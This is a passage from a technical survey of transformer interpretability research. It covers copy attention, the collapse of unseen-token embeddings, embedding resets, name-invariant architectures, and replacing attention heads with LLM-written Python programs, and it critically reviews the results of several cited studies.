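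Copy attention adds vectors, unlike the mixture in *Get To The Point*, which adds probabilities. The model then has to identify the copied token from its vector, which is hard if two names have nearly the same vector.

### Why unseen tokens become alike

Lazić and colleagues found that this is what happens to unseen tokens during training. They proved a lemma about the unembeddings wᵢ and wⱼ of two tokens that never occur as the right answer. After one step of gradient descent, the distance between the new vectors wᵢ′ and wⱼ′ satisfies

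‖wⱼ′ − wᵢ′‖ ≤ (1 − λη + ηr²p) ‖wⱼ − wᵢ‖

Here η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of weight decay, which shrinks all the unembeddings a little at every step. No final vector is longer than r, and p is the highest probability the model gives to either token on any training example. The distance shrinks whenever r²p < λ.

The condition holds once the model fits its training data well enough, since p then approaches zero, but it can be strict. In a model of width 1,024, layernorm produces vectors about 32 long unless it learns to rescale them, so r² is about 1,000. With λ = 0.001, p has to be below about one in a million. The lemma also applies to stochastic gradient descent, which uses a small batch of examples at each step, and it holds even while the rest of the network is changing. It requires a bound on the length of the final vectors, which layernorm provides.

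Training pushes the vectors of all unseen tokens away from the same final vectors, which makes them point in similar directions. Weight decay alone would shrink the distance between two of these vectors without changing the angle between them. For example, if two vectors start at (1, 0) and (0, 1), weight decay shrinks them to a tenth of their length, and the shared push adds (−0.5, −0.5) to each, they become (−0.4, −0.5) and (−0.5, −0.4), with a cosine of 0.98.

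The lemma doesn't cover AdamW, the method used to train most transformers. In experiments with AdamW, unseen tokens still became much more alike than seen ones, especially with layernorm and strong weight decay. This also happened to some extent without weight decay (λ = 0), which the lemma can't explain because it doesn't guarantee that the distance shrinks in that case. The shared push may be the main cause there.

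When a model uses one table for both embeddings and unembeddings, the collapse also makes unseen names hard to tell apart as inputs. The model can still distinguish a single unseen name from familiar ones, but several unseen names in the same problem have nearly identical embeddings.

### Active forgetting

One way to prevent the collapse is to reset all the embeddings to random values every so often. *Improving Language Plasticity via Pretraining with Active Forgetting* (2023) introduced this to help language models adapt to new languages, whose tokens they haven't seen. Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024), in *Dual Process Learning*, then applied it to tasks that a model should be able to do without knowing the words.

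Ordinary training can destroy a model's ability to handle words it has never seen. In one study, BERT-style models read sentences like "the gluck is wug", with random vectors in place of the noun and the adjective, and a classifier had to tell from the models' activations which was which. The classifier's accuracy rose early in the models' training and then fell to chance. A small transformer trained from scratch on a similar task, where it also had to output the words, lost the ability in the same way. Resetting its embeddings every 1,000 steps kept its accuracy on unseen words close to perfect.

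The resets also stop a model from memorizing anything useful about particular words. Anand and colleagues therefore tried temporary forgetting, which ends the resets partway through training. With suitable settings, the model then memorized common words and could still handle unseen ones. When fine-tuning the pretrained GPT-2 large, they replaced about 10% of the tokens in each step with random vectors and restored the original embeddings afterwards. This greatly improved its accuracy on syllogisms with an unseen term.

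### Results on logic problems

Lazić and colleagues tested copy attention, resets and varied data together. Their problems had 5 to 20 names and up to 40 rules, and the model had to write out its reasoning before answering. The models had 10 layers and 60 to 75 million parameters. Each name was a single token from a pool of 150, 600, 2,400 or 9,600, and another 100 tokens never occurred in training. In the tests, these held-out tokens replaced either the name in the query or all the names:

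| Model | Only the query's name is unseen | All names are unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, any pool of names | Fails | Fails |
| Copy attention, 150 to 2,400 names | Fails by the end of training | Fails |
| Copy attention, 9,600 names | Succeeds | Fails |
| Standard, frozen embeddings | Succeeds, but less accurate or needs more names | Same |
| Copy attention, frozen embeddings | Succeeds | Succeeds |
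| Standard, resets throughout training | Succeeds with enough names | Same |
| Copy attention, resets throughout training | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Standard, early resets only | Fails once the resets stop | Same |
| Copy attention, early resets only | Succeeds with 600 or more names | Same |

All versions of the model did well with familiar names. Varied data alone did not help the standard model with unseen names. Combining varied data with copy attention was enough for one unseen name but not for several, as expected from the collapse. With 600 or 2,400 names, models with copy attention could copy the unseen name early in training but later lost the ability.

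Most errors were false negatives, probably because a model can't prove anything about a name it can't write. Accuracies near 50% therefore mean very little here, since about half the queries were true and a model that always answered "no" would score about the same.

The last row suggests that the collapse is not the whole explanation. In those models, the unseen embeddings collapsed again after the resets stopped, to a cosine of about 0.9, but copy attention still worked. Lazić and colleagues think the attention was sharp enough to separate the names, which is possible at a cosine of 0.9. For example, if the embeddings have length 1 and the final vector has length 32 and points exactly along one name's embedding, the logits of two such names are 32 and 28.8. The right name then gets about 25 times the probability of the other.

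Early resets worked for Anand and colleagues without copy attention, but not for Lazić and colleagues. This may be because Anand and colleagues tested with new random vectors, which could not have collapsed, while Lazić and colleagues used held-out tokens from the vocabulary, whose vectors kept changing after the resets stopped. It is also unclear why freezing or resetting only the embeddings of the names worked less well than doing it for all tokens.

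Frozen embeddings are a poor choice for a general language model. In models with 4 to 16 layers trained on web text, freezing them made predictions considerably worse. Copy attention slightly improved predictions, mostly in small models and early in training.

### Unused tokens in Gemma 3

Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, has 99 tokens that its developers deliberately left unused so that others could give them a meaning later. Lazić and colleagues compared their embeddings with those of 100 ordinary tokens:

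| Model size | Average cosine, unused tokens | Average cosine, ordinary tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| 4 billion | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| 12 billion | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| 27 billion | 0.24 | 0.01 |

They then fine-tuned the smallest model on logic problems with 80 names. With adjectives or letters as names, it reached about 90% accuracy in under 500 steps. With unused tokens as names, it needed about 5,000 steps. The collapse may explain the delay, but the model has also already learned to use the embeddings of adjectives and letters, and letters often serve as variable names in its training data. Fine-tuning with new random vectors for the unused tokens would help separate the two explanations.

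Most unfamiliar names don't cause this problem, because a language model splits them into several familiar tokens. In a preliminary test, Lazić and colleagues trained models on names of up to two, three, four or five tokens. The models handled new names of the same lengths well, but did worse on names one token longer than any in training. Models trained on short names often cut off the longer ones, and those trained on longer names confused names that began the same way.

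### How much variety is enough?

Guan and Bradic (2026), in *When Symbol Names Should Not Matter*, offer a theory of why varied names help a model label new examples. Consider telling ABA from ABB. An ideal classifier would respond only to the pattern, but a trained one also picks up accidents, such as "ks" occurring in two training examples. Guan and Bradic represent these accidents as a collision graph, which links any two examples that share a name. (It also includes collisions with fixed words in the pattern, if there are any.)

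A trained classifier's score for an example with new names provably equals the ideal score plus an error caused by the collisions. If the ideal score is further from the decision boundary than the error can move it, the classifier assigns the right label with high probability.

With a pool of m equally likely names and two names per example, the chance that two examples share a name is (4m − 6)/(m(m − 1)), which is about 4% for 100 names and 0.4% for 1,000. Accuracy also depends on which examples share names, so two datasets can lead to different accuracy even if they use every name equally often and have the same number of pairs that share a name. In one case from Guan and Bradic, half of all pairs with one ABA and one ABB example match in exactly one of their two names, but the effects of these matches cancel out.

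The theory assumes a fixed set of labels and a one-layer transformer in which only the last layer learns, so it doesn't cover the collapse or the problem of writing a new name. Guan and Bradic's experiments support the distinction between labeling and copying. Boix-Adserà and colleagues' change to the query-key circuit helped most with telling ABA from ABB. Their change to the output-value circuit mattered more when the model had to output the most frequent of three tokens.

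### Making names interchangeable by design

An architecture can guarantee that names are interchangeable, so the model doesn't have to learn this from varied data. In *Names Don't Matter*, Işık and Li (2026) give the model a separate copy of the residual stream for each name. In the copy for "x", every "x" has one special embedding and all other names share another. The copies use the same weights and exchange information through attention to a combined version. The logit for "x" comes from the copy for "x", so the model doesn't need a learned vector for each name. Renaming the variables in the input renames them in the output and changes nothing else.

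They tested this on finding values that make a logical formula true, with training data that always introduced the names in the same order. On formulas without this restriction, a standard transformer was 42% accurate and theirs was 98%. The best version of their model, trained with five names, was 95% accurate on longer formulas with up to ten names. GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, is not guaranteed to give equivalent answers when names are swapped, and swapping them usually changed which values it chose, but it got 99.7% on the ordinary test. Exact invariance is therefore not necessary for high accuracy, at least in a large model that can reason before it answers.

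The compute needed for attention grows in proportion to the number of names. Using up to ten names was practical, but a long program or proof may have hundreds. The model also can't write a name that is missing from its input, because that name has no copy of the stream.

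## Replacing trained heads with short programs

Copy attention and the other added heads were part of a model from the start of training, so the rest of the network could adapt to them. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) changed models that were already trained. They had a language model write short Python functions that predict from the text alone where a head attends. They then used the best function for a head, instead of its queries and keys, to set its attention while the model ran. If the model's predictions hardly change, either the function has captured the part of the head's attention that matters, or the head didn't matter much.

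### Heads that ignore the words

In 2020, two teams showed that translation models can do without most learned attention patterns. Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann (2020), in *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, fixed the patterns of seven of the eight heads in every encoder layer before training. Three of these heads attended to the current, previous or next token. The other four spread their attention over the words further left, the words further right, or the whole sentence with most of the weight near its start or end. The model scored 24.6 from English to German on BLEU, a 100-point measure of similarity to human translations, compared with 25.0 for the standard model. With less training data, the fixed patterns raised the score from Vietnamese to English from 26.2 to 29.2.

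*Hard-Coded Gaussian Attention for Neural Machine Translation* (You, Sun and Iyyer, 2020) also fixed the heads the decoder uses to read its own output. Each head's attention was a narrow bell curve centered on the current token or one of its neighbors. In English-to-German translation, this worked as well as learned attention (30.3 BLEU against 30.0). But also fixing the heads the decoder uses to read the original sentence lowered the score to 21.1. Those heads have to find the word to translate next, and word order differs between languages, so position alone is a poor guide. A single learned head for this job brought the score back up to about 28.

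Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, took BERT and similar trained encoders and replaced heads' attention with fixed patterns, each the head's average over many texts. Replacing half of the heads made little difference, and replacing all of them lowered scores on six tasks by 8% on average. Better models lost more. However, the researchers trained a new classifier on top of each altered model, which could make up for some of the damage, and the tasks involved labeling words and sentences rather than writing text.

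An average pattern also can't follow a repeated name, which may be anywhere in the text. A program can, because it reads the words.

### Writing and scoring the programs

Hayes and colleagues recorded the attention of all 1,664 heads in four models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. For each head, they gave Claude Sonnet 4 a summary of its strongest attention weights and asked it to write a function that would reproduce them. They then showed it the function's best and worst predictions and asked for one revision. The functions could use standard software for parsing grammar. The whole library of functions cost about $150 to produce.

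Hayes, Andreas and Li, in *ViewLLM*, an earlier page about the project, give a program for heads that attend to the next token. In a slightly simplified form, it looks like this:

```
def next_token(tokens):
    n = len(tokens)
    A = np.zeros((n, n))
    for i in range(1, n - 1):
        A[i, i + 1] = 1
    A[0, 0] = A[n - 1, 0] = 1
    return A
```

Row i of the grid A contains the attention from token i. Each token gives all its attention to the next one, except for the first and last tokens, which attend to the first. This pattern is only possible in models like BERT, where tokens can attend to later ones. Nearly the same program, with i − 1 in place of i + 1, describes a previous-token head, which is the first part of an induction circuit.

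To score a program, Hayes and colleagues compared its grid Â with the head's real grid A:

overlap = Σ min(Aᵢⱼ, Âᵢⱼ) / Σ max(Aᵢⱼ, Âᵢⱼ)

Both sums cover all pairs of tokens. Suppose a token gives 0.7 of its attention to "map" and 0.3 to "Bob", and the program predicts 1 for "map". The smaller values add up to 0.7 and the larger ones to 1.3, so the overlap is 0.7/1.3, or 54%, even though 70% of the attention goes to the token the program predicted. By the same arithmetic, an overlap of 69% means that about 82% of the attention goes where the program predicts.

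They then tried every program in the library on every head and kept the best match for each head. The mean overlap was 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and 79% for Llama-3B. BERT's heads were much harder to match. These figures are uncertain because an appendix gives lower means, 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama, without explaining the difference. The appendix also describes Llama-3B's matches as moderate and GPT-2's as stronger, which is hard to reconcile with Llama-3B's higher mean.

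According to the appendix, the program written for a head had a mean overlap of only 46% in GPT-2 and 28% in TinyLlama, and a program written for another head did better more than 95% of the time. So the language model wasn't very good at explaining the head it was given. The higher scores come from choosing among a large set of programs, some of which fit many heads.

### Replacing a head or just deleting it

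Hayes and colleagues replaced the best-matched heads first. With a quarter of the heads replaced in GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama-3B, they report an average rise in perplexity "as low as" 16%, so it's unclear whether all three models did this well. A 16% rise means the model gave the actual next token about 14% less probability on average (geometric mean). That isn't negligible, given that adding relational heads had lowered perplexity by only 1.5–5%. The test also used TinyStories, the same collection the programs came from.

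On six multiple-choice benchmarks about science and everyday reasoning, accuracy didn't fall significantly until 30–40% of the heads had been replaced with short programs. The evaluation used only 200 questions per benchmark, so a real loss of a few points could easily go unnoticed.

They ran two controls, replacing the same heads in the same order:

| Control | Perplexity | Multiple-choice questions |
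|---|---|---|
| A program from the wrong category | Rises by over 1,000% within the first 5–10% of heads | Llama-3B is near chance on most benchmarks with 25% of heads replaced |
| Deleting the head | Worse than the right programs in GPT-2 and Llama-3B, but no different in TinyLlama up to about 25% of heads | Almost no different from the right programs in GPT-2 up to about half of the heads, and in TinyLlama up to about a third |

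In GPT-2, and in TinyLlama up to about a third of the heads, replacing heads with programs did no better on the questions than deleting them, so the 30–40% figure mostly shows that these benchmarks don't need those heads. Hayes and colleagues think that many of the heads they replaced first are attention sinks, which attend mainly to the first token and contribute very little. A substantial share of GPT-2's heads matched programs that attend this way. The perplexity results for GPT-2 and Llama-3B are better evidence for the programs, since deletion did more harm than replacement at every level tested.

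It is less clear that the programs' rules about particular words matter. Some of the damage in the wrong-category control may occur because a program makes an idle head attend to ordinary words, and the head's trained weights then write strong signals that later layers aren't adapted to. Deleting the head avoids this, which would explain why deletion is less harmful than a wrong program. A more informative control would give each head its average attention pattern, as Hassid and colleagues did. If perplexity stayed just as low, the programs' ability to respond to the text would be adding nothing.

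### Heads that copy or bind

The programs replace only the attention pattern, which determines where the head reads. The head's trained value and output matrices still determine what it writes. Even a perfect program for an induction head would therefore explain how the head finds the token to copy, but not how it copies it.

Hayes and colleagues chose heads by overlap and didn't single out any induction, name mover or binding heads for testing. Overlap can be high even if a program misses every important case. Suppose an induction head reads 100 tokens. At 90 of them, nothing matches and it attends to the first token. At the other 10, it attends to the token it should copy. A program that always attends to the first token gets an overlap of 90/110, or 82%, which is above the mean for all three models, even though it misses all 10 matches. Children's stories repeat names often, so failure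 to copy them may account for part of the rise in perplexity, but an average over all tokens can't show whether it does.

Induction itself is easy to write as a program, because the repeated tokens are visible in the text.

Heads that bind symbols are harder to replace because a program gets only the text, while a real head reads a residual stream that earlier heads have changed. To make a name mover head attend to "Mary", the program would have to detect that "John" occurs twice, which other heads do in the model. To find what Bob has after he trades the map for a lamp, it would have to interpret the trade. Such a program might predict the head's attention well, but it would describe the work of a whole circuit. It would also cut the head off from that circuit, so exchanging the binding IDs of Ann and Bob could no longer change where the head attends.

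In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found a clear case of attention that depends on more than the words. In a text about a trip to Zambia, a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had written information about Zambia at that position. When they changed "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. The tokens alone give no obvious reason to expect either result.

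They also found a head with three unrelated behaviors. It linked the pieces of split words, linked line breaks to earlier line breaks, and linked the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". The link between year tokens was strong only for the years 1000 to 1986. A program based on children's stories could easily leave out the year behavior, since such stories rarely mention years.

Dividing the work between a program and trained weights would suit a third head much better. In a poem, this head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" and raised the probability of another line break. Luger and colleagues found that it matched words by sound but copied like an ordinary induction head. A program with a rhyming dictionary might be able to take over the matching and leave the copying to the trained weights.

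### Hand-built induction heads

Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Language Learning*, had already used a fixed rule for induction, but they built it in before training. They first trained models on strings from randomly generated artificial languages, with a new language in every text. In a transformer, two early heads attended to the previous token, and a later head attended to tokens that had followed the same two tokens before. Akyürek and colleagues then wrote this pattern into layers of their own:

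output at t = W₁hₜ + W₂ · (average of h over the matching positions)

Here h is the residual stream, and the matching positions are those that follow an earlier occurrence of the last n tokens. The layer uses this fixed rule to choose where to read, and learns W₁ and W₂ in training. Adding three such layers, with n = 1, 2 and 3, raised the accuracy of RetNet, a model without standard attention, from 80% to 94% on the artificial languages. An ordinary transformer reached 92.6%.

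The layers also helped with real text. In models with 340 million parameters, Akyürek and colleagues replaced two ordinary layers with two sets of three matching layers, without changing the number of parameters. This lowered a transformer's perplexity from 16.96 to 15.82. In another model, GLA, matching only single tokens lowered perplexity from 15.65 to 15.54, and matching up to three tokens lowered it to 15.24, so most of the gain came from longer matches.

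Kim, Mantena and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Language Modeling via Induction-Head Ngram Models*, added a hand-built induction head to an n-gram model so that people could see where its predictions came from. The later version, *Interpretable Next-token Prediction via the Generalized Induction Head* (2025), combines exact matches with fuzzy ones, using a neural network to measure how similar two passages are. Exact matching alone would be a poor substitute for many trained heads, because the circuits that D'Angelo and colleagues studied also give weight to partial matches. Using three match lengths, as Akyürek and colleagues did, can partly make up for this, since later layers can learn how much to rely on each length.

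### Putting a designed head into a trained model

A program that replaces a head in a trained model has to use the model's own tokens, make the attention weights in each row add up to 1, and ignore later words. Hayes and colleagues told the language model to set all attention to later tokens to zero, but their functions received the whole sentence. A function that parses the sentence could therefore let a later word influence which earlier word a token attends to. This would give the trained model a small unfair advantage in tests, and it wouldn't work when the model writes new text, because the later words don't exist yet.

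The program also needs a rule for when the head should do nothing. If an induction program spread its attention over the whole text whenever it found no match, the head would add a mixture of irrelevant words to the residual stream at most positions. The program can avoid this, without any change to the weights, by putting its attention where the head usually does when there is no match.

A head that attends to the right position can still fail if its trained weights send the wrong information from there. In the stories that Prakash and colleagues studied, making the first lookup attend to "beer" wouldn't make it copy the word, because that lookup retrieves only the drink's order number. A designed head that should copy words may therefore need its own value and output matrices. If the model uses the same table to read and write tokens, the head can simply send raw embeddings, as copy attention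 does. Without retraining, though, someone would have to choose how strong the signal is. Other layers will override a signal that is too weak, and one that is too strong will make the model copy when it shouldn't. Akyürek and colleagues avoided this problem by training the model with the new layers in place.

To test program replacement on copying directly, researchers could run a model on repeated random tokens and replace its known induction heads with the matching program. They would replace all the induction heads at once, since backup heads can hide the effect of replacing only one. They would then compare the program with deleting the heads and with using each head's average attention. For binding, they could use stories in which Ann and Bob trade objects, and check whether the program still finds the right object when the trade is reworded.
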